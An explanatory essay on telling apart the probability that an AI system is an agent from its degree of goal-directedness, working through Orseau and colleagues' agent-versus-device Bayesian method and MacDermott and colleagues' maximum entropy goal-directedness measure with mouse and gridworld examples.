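# The Probability That an AI System Is an Agent and the Degree of Its Agency

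## How likely a system is to be an agent, and how much of an agent it is

The sentence "this system is 0.5 an agent" can mean two things. One is that the system either is or isn't an agent, and an observer thinks both are equally likely. The other is that the system lies halfway along a scale from no agency to full agency, which an observer could be certain about.

An agent, roughly, is a system that pursues goals. Philosophers have long asked which things are agents, and some AI researchers now use calculations to study the question in AI systems, though they calculate different quantities. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent, given how it has behaved. This probability is a credence, an observer's degree of belief that the system is an agent, from 0 (certain that it is not) to 1 (certain that it is). *Measuring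 Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calculates the extent to which a system pursues a goal. This is a degree of goal-directedness, the part of agency that consists in acting to bring about particular outcomes, and it does not depend on what anyone believes about the system.

The probability that a system is an agent differs from its degree of agency, much as the probability that a basketball player is over two metres tall differs from the player's height. Before meeting a player who is 1.99 metres tall, a journalist might put that probability at 0.5. Measuring the player lowers the probability to 0 but doesn't change the height. Neither number can be worked out from the other, since a probability of 0.99 is consistent with a height of 2.01 metres or 2.20 metres. Similarly, someone can be nearly certain that a system is an agent without knowing how much of an agent it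 is.

The parallel works better with "over two metres" than with "tall" because "over two metres" has a precise boundary, so there is a fact about which the journalist's credence can be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "tall" as an example of a vague word, with a man of 1.8 metres as the borderline case, and measuring him would not settle whether he is tall. Whether "agent" has a precise boundary is a harder question, but the probability that a system is an agent and the degree of its agency are easiest to tell apart if it does.

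People who disagree about the risks from AI have a practical reason to distinguish the probability that a system is an agent from the degree of its agency. MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. The worry is that a capable system with a goal at odds with human interests could become an adversary. Suppose that two people both rate a new model at 0.5. The first means that the model is as likely as not to be an agent, and wants more tests before anybody relies on it. The second means that the model is halfway along the scale of agency, thinks that the testing is done, and may even be pleased with the result. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues ask whether engineers could get most of the benefits of AI with a fraction of the danger by building systems that are only partly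 goal-directed.

### The intentional stance

Both calculations start from Daniel Dennett's philosophy of intentional systems, a notion he introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. On the physical stance, a predictor uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. On the design stance, the predictor ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how someone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it.

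The intentional stance is for cases where even the design is out of practical reach. It goes in steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Applied to a chess opponent, this narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with any merit, and it requires no knowledge of the opponent's brain or program.

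Dennett raises the worry that the intentional stance works on anything, using the lectern in the lecture room as his example. One can predict that the lectern will stay put by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. But everyone already knew that it would stay put, so Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power.

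Dennett argues that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. This holds even if a cleverer observer could do without the stance. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from the behavior of particles. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order for shares. The stance also captures more about some systems than others. The difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though a very great one. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which a thermostat, made gradually fancier, begins really to represent the world around it.

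An observer can use Dennett's view to estimate either the probability that a system is an agent or its degree of agency. A credence is a natural way to answer whether a goal or a mechanism gives the better account of the system, while the degree of agency is how much the goal helps in predicting the system.

Orseau and colleagues leave the design stance aside and describe a system either as a device or as an agent. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs and mentions no goal, while an agent description names the goal that the system pursues. They borrow the examples of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer from Dennett. The device description is better for a thrown stone, because Newton's laws directly give the parabola it follows, which "it wants to reach the ground" leaves unexplained. Neither description is clearly better for the thermostat, because "if the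 room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The agent description is better for the move-choosing network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. Although the network is purely reactive when it runs without look-ahead search, "it wants to win at go" describes it in one line, while a mechanical description would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary weights.

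### A mouse, its goal and Bayes' rule

MacDermott and colleagues explain their measure with a simulated mouse, and the same example can illustrate the little mathematics that both numbers need. The mouse starts in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to its left or its right, and the mouse can see which side it is on.

The mouse's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. A utility function represents a goal by assigning a value to each outcome, in this case +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. One utility function is compatible with many policies, from always getting the cheese to wandering at random.

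Two hypotheses might explain the behavior of a mouse whose policy is unknown. The agent hypothesis is that it pursues the cheese imperfectly, going the right way 80% of the time. The device hypothesis is that it goes left or right at random, regardless of where the cheese is. An observer watches five runs, and the mouse goes toward the cheese on the first four and away from it on the last.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis is true. For the agent hypothesis, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.082. For the device hypothesis, it is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. Neither figure is the probability that the mouse is an agent. Both are small because any exact sequence of five runs is improbable. The evidence depends on their ratio, the Bayes factor, which is about 2.6 in favour of the agent hypothesis.

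Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into credences. It multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by the credence that the observer gave it beforehand (the prior), and then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

P(agent | runs) = prior(agent) × likelihood(agent) ÷ [prior(agent) × likelihood(agent) + prior(device) × likelihood(device)]

If the observer starts undecided, with a prior of 0.5 on each side, the priors cancel. The posterior probability, which is the observer's credence after updating on the five runs, is then 0.082 ÷ (0.082 + 0.031), or 0.72.

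Multiplication becomes unwieldy over hundreds of runs, so it helps to take natural logarithms, which turn products into sums measured in nats. Each run to the cheese adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47 nats, in favour of the agent, and each run away from it subtracts 0.92. Four runs to the cheese and one away total 0.96 nats, which is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. A total of zero favours neither hypothesis. Logarithms also separate cases that look alike as probabilities. An observer who starts undecided needs about 4.6 nats of evidence to reach a credence of 0.99 and about 9.2 to reach 0.9999. Orseau and colleagues print negative logarithms next to their posteriors because they usually find them more informative.

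### Three tests

Suppose the observer keeps watching, and the mouse keeps going to the cheese on four runs out of five. A second observer, who started out far more sceptical, watches too.

| Runs watched | Runs to the cheese | Evidence for "agent" (nats) | Credence, from a prior of 0.5 | Credence, from a prior of 0.1 | Estimated rate of going to the cheese (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
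| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | none yet |
| 5 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.80 ± 0.18 |
| 25 | 20 | 4.82 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 100 | 80 | 19.27 | above 0.999999 | above 0.999999 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

The last column is a rough stand-in for the amount. (MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, turns a rate of 0.8 into 0.19 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 for this mouse. A score of 0.5 on that measure would not be halfway, which is one more way to misread a bare number.)

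**More evidence moves a credence towards 0 or 1, but it makes an estimate of an amount more precise.** Down the table, the credences rise towards 1, while the estimated rate stays at 0.80 and its margin of error shrinks. Real estimates vary more than these figures do, but they settle at the true value instead of moving towards an end of the scale.

Evidence changes a credence only when the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. If the random device is replaced with one that follows the rule "turn towards the smell of cheese four times in five", which mentions no goal, both hypotheses give every run the same likelihood. The Bayes factor stays at 1, and an observer who started at 0.5 is still at 0.5 after a thousand runs. The same problem arises with the thermostat. The credence remains at 0.5 because the two descriptions predict the behaviour equally well. It can be mistaken for a measurement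 of half-agency, but the mouse might be very good or very poor at pursuing cheese.

**Two observers can rationally hold different credences about one system.** After five runs the undecided observer is at 0.72 and the sceptic at 0.23, and both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such different *priors* can both be reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which they take to mean roughly that credence should be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. *Permissivism* (Smith, 2023) surveys the wider dispute with the example of jurors who have sat through the same trial. Permissivists hold that the jurors can rationally reach different opinions on the same evidence,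 and impermissivists deny it.

The test doesn't depend on how that argument is settled, because observers of an AI system seldom have the same evidence. An engineer who has read the training records and a user who has had two conversations with the model can reasonably disagree about how likely it is to be an agent. Degree of agency is different. If the engineer scores the mouse at 0.19 nats and the user scores it at 0.40, on the same measure and for the same goal, at least one of them has made a mistake. They also have to agree on what they are measuring. In their post on agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones whose sprinkler has broken. He has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be free to walk around his garden.

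Retraining an AI system, which means adjusting its internal parameters so that it behaves differently, can change how much of an agent it is without changing an observer's credence that it is one. Suppose someone retrains the mouse overnight, and it now goes to the cheese 99 times in 100. The mouse is more of an agent before anybody has watched a new run, and an observer who hasn't heard about the retraining has the same credence as before. Watching the original mouse for another thousand runs can change every observer's credence, but it leaves the mouse as it was unless somebody feeds the results back into training.

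These tests are useful because the wording of results can mislead. The posterior that Orseau and colleagues compute is a credence, since more evidence or a different prior would change it, and simply watching the system is enough to do so. Yet their conclusion presents it as an answer to "how much sense it makes" to call a system an agent, which sounds like an amount of agency.

### Verdicts with no number

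Some methods only sort systems into agents and non-agents. They don't estimate how likely a system is to be an agent or how strongly it pursues its goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues' 2023 causal method draws only this binary distinction.

Whether a system is classed as an agent can depend on whether the cut-off applies to the credence that it is an agent or to its success rate. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese on 55 runs in 100, and an observer starts undecided between the hypotheses that it pursues the cheese feebly and that it moves at random. After 2,000 runs, 1,100 of them to the cheese, the evidence for feeble pursuit is about 10 nats, and the observer's credence in it is above 0.9999. The mouse is therefore an agent under a rule that requires a credence above 0.95, but not under one that requires a success rate of at least 0.8, and another 2,000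 runs would not help it meet the second requirement.

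## How comparing agent and device models gives a probability

The observer of the mouse compared one agent, with a known goal and a known rate of mistakes, with one device that moved at random. A real system might have any of many goals or follow any of many rules, and an observer who considered only one goal and one rule could get almost any answer. Orseau and colleagues therefore average over many possible agents and many possible devices, then use Bayes' rule to compare the two averages.

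### Two averages and a ratio

At each time step, the observer records the system's input (an observation) and output (an action). The full record is called a trajectory, and it is the only evidence the calculation uses.

A device is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next action, given the record so far. The observer gives each rule d a prior weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the probabilities that the rules gave to what the system actually did:

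M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | observations, d)

Statisticians call such an average a mixture. M_d is the likelihood of the hypothesis that the system is some device or other.

Agents take more work, because a goal predicts nothing until somebody works out how to pursue it. For each goal, written as a utility function u, the observer computes the best action in every situation. Few agents are perfect, so Orseau and colleagues add a rate of mistakes, ε. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes one of the best actions, and with probability ε it takes one of the others. The observer doesn't know ε either, and averages over every value from 0 to 1 before averaging over goals:

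M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | observations, u)

Not knowing ε can weaken the evidence that a system is an agent. The mouse went to the cheese on four runs out of five. The likelihood of that record is 0.082 for an agent known to go the right way 80% of the time. Averaging over all values of ε lowers this to 1/30, or 0.033, because the average includes agents that go the wrong way nearly every time. The likelihood for the random device is still 0.031, so the Bayes factor drops from 2.6 to less than 1.1, and the credence that the mouse is an agent drops from 0.72 to 0.52.

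The last step gives "agent" and "device" a prior of one half each. The halves cancel, which leaves

P(agent | trajectory) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

The formula leaves no room for a third possibility, which turns out to matter.

### Paying for complicated descriptions

In principle, the population of devices could include every rule that a computer can follow. Orseau and colleagues first suggest weights devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. A rule whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If the system follows a rule of ℓ bits, the log-probability that the mixture assigns to the trajectory is at most about 0.69ℓ nats lower than the rule's, however long the trajectory is.

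One of those programs, however, is an interpreter that takes in a goal and works out the best actions. Combined with a goal, it makes a device that behaves exactly as the agent would, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed the penalty for the interpreter's length. A 100-bit interpreter would cap the evidence for "agent" at about 69 nats. That cap is high enough to allow strong evidence, but a shorter interpreter would lower it, and the interpreter's length depends on the programming language.

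Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior penalizes a program for its computing time as well as its length, so a device program that plans internally gets a lower prior probability. But the agent description has no penalty for the computing time its planning takes, and Orseau and colleagues point out that this biases the comparison toward agents. If any device can be described as an agent with some suitable goal, everything may be classified as an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty for agents, so that a goal of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−2ℓ).

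They offer the doubling only as an example, and their argument gives no particular reason to choose a factor of two. For a goal that takes 10 bits to describe, doubling lowers the weight from about one in a thousand to about one in a million, a penalty of 6.9 nats for the agent hypothesis. The experiments below use equal weights instead, but one of their results favours "agent" by 6.85 nats, which a 6.9-nat penalty would reverse.

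The thermostat's rule and its goal predict the same behaviour, so only the lengths of their descriptions can separate them. If each takes 20 bits, the credence that the thermostat is an agent is 0.5. If the goal is one bit shorter, the credence is 0.67, and if it is three bits shorter, 0.89. If the goal's length is penalised twice, a 20-bit goal loses to a 20-bit rule by about a million to one, before any small penalty for the rule's running time. The near-tie that the example is meant to show therefore depends on penalising agents and devices at the same rate.

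### A triangle and four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan of square cells. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four fixed balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta.

The devices here respond only to the kind of cell in front of them (six kinds) and their last move (four), which makes 24 contexts. A deterministic rule picks one of four moves for each context, so there are 4²⁴ rules, or about 10¹⁴. The device mixture also allows for lapses, and it learns each context separately. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made a certain move m times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (m + 1) ÷ (n + 4) on the next visit. If the triangle always makes the same move in a context, that move therefore has a probability of 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 on the second and 1/2 on the third.

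The agents know the floor plan and have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights.

The scores below are negative log likelihoods in nats, so a lower score is a better fit.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description, and its lead | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.47 | about 290 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.46 | about 110 billion to 1 |
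| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.85 | about 944 to 1 |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.49 | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Switched goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 34.18 | about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.47 | about 12 to 1 |

Take the straight run to the magenta balloon. The agent mixture leads by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, and e^6.85 is about 944. With equal priors those are also the posterior odds, so the credence that the triangle is an agent is 944 ÷ 945, or 0.999. Orseau and colleagues print this as 1.00. They also print 1.00 for the triangle that switched goals, where the odds are 700 trillion to 1, and only the logarithms tell the two cases apart. (The leads in the table come from the likelihoods. The log posteriors that the paper prints for circling and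 wall-following, 19.40 and 17.24, don't quite match them, though the verdicts are the same either way.)

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it gave stronger evidence of agency than the straight route did (11.49 nats against 6.85). Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the blue balloon being hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. Treating the posterior as an amount of agency would therefore mean ranking the triangle that wandered above the one that went straight to its target.

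The switching case shows how much the answer depends on the observer's assumptions about agents. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards the green one before it arrives. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.14, and the odds favour "device" by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allow an agent to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The score for the same moves falls to 30.30, and the odds favour "agent" by 700 trillion to one. When an agent doesn't switch, allowing for switches raises the score by at most the logarithm of t + 1, or about 4.6 nats after 100 steps.

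The same calculation gives a credence in each goal at every step. From step 3 to step 19, the triangle seems to be heading for a target other than the magenta balloon, but the credences don't yet show which one. After the turn, they favor green clearly only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

### When both descriptions fit badly

In the random walk, the triangle chose among its four moves uniformly at random, so no rule explains them. The posterior is still 0.92 for "device", which looks like a fairly confident finding that the triangle followed a simple rule.

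An observer who gives each of the triangle's four possible moves a probability of 1/4 has a log loss of 1.386 nats per step, or 138.6 nats over 100 steps. The device mixture's loss was 141.64 nats and the agent mixture's was 144.11, so both did worse than guessing. The device mixture did worse because it learned patterns from noise. For instance, when the cell ahead was empty and the last move was to the left, the triangle went up four times, down five, left twice and right five times. By the paper's formula, learning those frequencies gave a loss of 24.1 nats, compared with 22.2 for guessing.

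If we add uniform guessing to the two mixtures and give it a third of the prior, its posterior probability is about 0.95, while "device" falls to 0.05 and "agent" to 0.004. The earlier 0.92 for "device" meant only that it fit better than "agent", though both fit poorly. We can't tell from a posterior over just those two models that both are poor, because the quality of fit they share cancels out of the ratio.

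The comparison also classifies the circling triangle as a device, but with much better reason. Over its 25 steps, the device mixture has a log loss of 18.01 nats, compared with 34.7 for uniform guessing. The agent mixture does worse than guessing, at 37.48. An observer who also reports the score for guessing can therefore tell the circling triangle from the random one. MacDermott and colleagues build this comparison into their measure by subtracting the accuracy of uniform guessing.

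### Goals that fit anything

Orseau and colleagues picked the four goals by hand, and adding another can reverse the result. A fifth "goal" could be that of an agent that doesn't care where it goes, with all five goals weighted equally. No move is a mistake for this agent, so it is equally likely to make each of the four possible moves. That describes the random walk perfectly, so the posterior changes from 0.92 for "device" to roughly 0.8 for "agent".

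*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes this point more generally. If any utility function is allowed, anything can count as an agent, and a constant utility function avoids false predictions only because it makes no substantial ones.

Contrived goals cause the opposite problem, because they predict too exactly. The wall-following triangle could be an agent whose goal is to turn at each wall exactly as it does, and which can no longer succeed if it ever does otherwise. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some such combination of goal and beliefs. They present the theorem as a challenge to the approach of the 2018 paper, which Simon McGregor also worked on. The theorem implies that a test can't identify agents by the optimality of their behaviour alone.

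Orseau and colleagues' defence has to rest on description length. A contrived goal has to spell out the whole rule, so its description will usually be at least as long as the rule's, and the double penalty then makes it much less probable. This seems right, but it means that much of the result that seemed to come from the evidence comes from the prior over goals.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) built small environments in which actions led to random places, drew 10,000 reward functions (numerical goals) at random, and computed the best policy for each. The policies were spread almost evenly, and the most common one came up at most three times. This suggests that in such environments, an observer who assumes that a system is pursuing some goal can predict almost nothing about its behaviour unless they also assume which goals are likely. McGregor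 and colleagues' framework shows which goals and beliefs are consistent with a behaviour but can't rank them. They suspect that a way to rank them will come from the limits on what a real agent can compute.

Another weak point is that the model spreads an agent's errors evenly over the wrong moves, at the same rate in every situation. An average chess player is clearly trying to win, but often loses by missing the same kinds of threat. The general theory does let an agent have an imperfect picture of its environment and learn, but the experiments don't test this because the gridworld agents already know the map.

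### A binary choice and a rock in a pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the causal method that gives only verdicts, contains two objections to Orseau and colleagues' approach. They are stated in terms of compression, which comes to the same arithmetic. Writing down the circling triangle's 25 moves takes 50 bits at two bits a move, 26 bits with the device mixture, and 54 bits with the agent mixture.

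Their first objection is that compression achieves little when few behaviours are possible. A system that sets one binary variable already has a very short description, and a goal can't shorten it much. This is correct, and it also limits the result for the mouse. The mouse sees the cheese on the left or the right and goes left or right, so it could follow only four deterministic rules. An observer who splits the device prior equally among them gives the true rule a quarter of it. Even if the mouse goes to the cheese every time for a year, the evidence can't favour an agent description by more than four to one, and the credence that the mouse is an agent can't pass 0.8. For a system that makes one binary choice and observes nothing, the ceiling is 0.67.

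This ceiling seems tolerable for a credence, because a goal and a rule that predict the same few actions are hard to tell apart by observation, and an intermediate probability reflects that uncertainty. It is more of a problem for someone who wants to classify the system as an agent or a device. The ceiling matters less for more complicated systems, since with 10¹⁴ possible rules it is too high to reach.

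The other objection concerns a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, and Kenton and colleagues argue that a method that considers only what a system actually does may therefore class it as an agent.

The rock poses little problem. "It stays where it is" predicts its behaviour perfectly and is hardly longer than "it wants to stop the water", so the agent description has no real advantage. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' measure using a similar example, a stone that craves cheese and can't move. If a stone can do only one thing, every hypothesis gives its behaviour a likelihood of 1, and the posterior stays at the prior. Orseau and colleagues' formula would thus give the stone a 0.5 probability of being an agent. That is far too high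 because the formula uses equal priors, and a sensible prior for a stone would be much lower.

The gridworld provides a better example than the rock. The experimenter can make the triangle follow any chosen sequence of moves. A triangle following such a script to the magenta balloon would make the same moves even if somebody moved the balloon to the far side of the grid, yet the calculation would still give odds of 944 to 1 that it is an agent. One could reply that the goal belongs to the experimenter, and that the triangle and the experimenter together make up an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about thermostats. They don't count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. But they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known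 the heater would cool the room.

They treat trained AI systems in the same way. After training, a policy is usually frozen and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so they count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, count AlphaGo's move-choosing network as an agent. Observing more games of Go wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what should count as agency.

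Even if Orseau and colleagues are right on that question, the inferred goal may not predict what the system does in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a system acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on what its past behaviour can reveal about its behaviour in a new environment. The scripted triangle is an extreme case, because its next moves might not fit the magenta goal even though its past moves would fit it perfectly.

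### Later versions

The method has had more critics than users. Xu and Rivera, whose own work is close to it, note that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small gridworlds. Their alternative compares two ways of producing a policy. One draws a policy completely at random, and the other draws a goal at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. They define the goal-directedness of a policy as

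G = P(policy | drawn through a goal) ÷ P(policy | drawn at random)

G is a Bayes factor. If both ways of drawing the policy are equally likely beforehand, G equals P ÷ (1 − P), where P is the posterior probability that the policy was drawn through a goal. A P of 0.9 therefore gives a G of 9. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate P, so they don't have to sum over every possible goal. In environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state, and the next was how many other states it could reach. Policies drawn through goals tended to keep moving and to keep many other states within reach.

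Xu and Rivera call G an amount of goal-directedness, although they derive it from a probability calculation. This description has some merit because the evidence is the entire policy, which leaves no further behavior to observe. But G also depends on which goals the researchers include in the draw, so changing those goals would change G even if the policy stayed the same.

Orseau and colleagues' calculation is harder to apply to language models than to gridworlds. Its agent side is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

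Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask only whether a system's internal workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them, without comparing this description with others. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world.) Their approach avoids the choice of priors but doesn't measure how much the agent description helps.

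Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 definition, which Xu and Rivera compare with Orseau and colleagues' method, also uses description length but gives an amount of agency rather than a probability. For each goal, it takes the length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system at that goal, and subtracts the length of the goal. The system's score is the largest difference across all goals. If a goal takes 50 bits to state, and the simplest policy that does as well as the system takes 5,000, the system scores at least 4,950. A policy drawn at random scores close to zero, because a goal that only this policy can satisfy takes about as many bits to state as the policy itself.

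## How maximum entropy goal-directedness gives an amount

Kosoy defines the amount of agency using the lengths of descriptions, which are hard to compute. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure based on predictions. They define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising that function.

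### From a goal to a prediction

"The mouse wants cheese" predicts nothing definite until somebody adds how good the mouse is at getting it. Orseau and colleagues averaged over every rate of mistakes. MEG uses whichever level of success fits the behaviour best:

1. Draw a causal model of the situation, and pick a decision variable (what the system does) and a target variable (what it might care about). For the mouse, these are the direction it takes and whether it gets the cheese.
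2. Pick a utility function over the target, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
3. Work out which levels of expected utility are attainable. The mouse can average anything from −1 to +1.
4. For each level, find the most random policy that reaches it.
5. Of all these policies, take the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
6. Subtract the score that uniform guessing would get.

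"Most random" means having the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. Among policies that get the cheese 80% of the time, the most random one finds it 80% of the time on each side. The mouse could also reach 80% by always finding the cheese on the left and finding it 60% of the time on the right, but wanting cheese doesn't explain why the two sides should differ. Using the most random policy therefore assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence.

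As a formula:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π*(D | s) − ln(1 ÷ n_D) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, and π* is any of the policies from step 4. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, s is what the system observes before each decision, and n_D is the number of options available at D. E_π averages over the system's actual behavior.

For a single decision, the policies from step 4 all have the same form: the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In longer tasks, the exponent also includes the value of later choices, which a computer works out backwards from the last step. This model of mistakes is more realistic than Orseau and colleagues' even spread over the wrong moves, because mistakes that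 lose more expected utility are less likely.

With utilities of +1 and −1, the model mouse goes to the cheese with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β). That equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, since 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the real mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite and the prediction is perfect, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

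The same sum gives the score for any other success rate:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score is far from linear in how often the mouse goes the right way. A mouse that does so about 89% of the time gets only half the maximum score.

As the bottom two rows show, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably gets it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They suggest, but don't adopt, the option of making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. The unsigned score shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, and the sign of β shows whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

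An observer who has only a record of runs can average over those runs instead of over the policy. The resulting estimate is slightly too high on average, though MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased, because the best-fitting β fits chance patterns in the runs. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0, but the estimate averages 0.12 nats from five runs and about 0.005 nats from 100.

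### What the score depends on

Utility has no natural unit, so a measure of goal-directedness shouldn't change when somebody doubles all the utilities. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the MEG score. When the utilities double, the best β halves, so the prediction stays the same. If β were fixed at 1, the average log-probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the mouse would seem keener on cheese only because the utilities were larger.

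They also prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no influence over. If every policy reaches the same expected utility, the most random one is uniform guessing, so the score is zero. This answers one of the objections from Rajcic and Søgaard, who imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Wandering about there is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, so they conclude that the definition is too permissive. But both behaviours score zero, which seems right. They reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true but harmless, because none of the behaviours is goal-directed towards it at all. The same reasoning applies to their example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, provided that all its moves lead to the same utility.

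The third result is that MEG always lies between 0, the score of a uniformly random policy, and the sum of ln(n_D) over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one.

So the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options. A mouse that makes ten separate choices like the original one, and gets each right 80% of the time, scores 1.93 nats, nearly three times the score of a perfect mouse with one choice. Raw scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable. The difference between a chess program's MEG and a thermostat's would mostly reflect the difference between their tasks.

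Dividing the score by its maximum would help a bit, because the 80% mouse would get 0.28 however many choices it made, but the result still wouldn't be a fraction of full goal-directedness in any ordinary sense. Suppose there are four directions and cheese in two of them. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69 out of a possible 1.39, because its goal doesn't determine which piece it will go for. Dividing would therefore give this mouse only about 0.5.

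Raising β improves the prediction as long as the real system gets more expected utility than the model policy, and worsens it after that. The best model therefore has the same expected utility as the system, so **for a given task and utility function, the score depends only on the expected utility the policy achieves**. A mouse that always chooses correctly when the answer is left, but only 60% of the time when it is right, gets the same 0.19 as the mouse that is equally accurate on both sides. A mouse that always goes left gets 0, even though its behavior is completely predictable.

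This gives some force to a criticism from Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the MEG paper. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar measures equate goal-directedness with performance, which arguably reveals more about what a system can do than about how far it is trying. The evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* illustrates the problem. A language model told to reach a goal square chose fewer optimal moves as the grid grew larger and more cluttered, though the instruction stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues propose a ratio:

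(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance with the system's capabilities − random performance)

Suppose a mouse smells the cheese on the correct side only 80% of the time and always follows the smell. It does as well as its sense of smell allows, so the ratio is 1, but its MEG is 0.19.

But MEG's value for this mouse depends on what the modeller has it observe. In the causal model above, the mouse observes where the cheese is. If it observes the smell instead, following the smell is the only optimal policy and MEG rises to its maximum of 0.69. So the criticism applies to limits on reasoning, such as an inability to plan ten moves ahead, which have no obvious place in the diagram, but not to limits on perception that the model includes.

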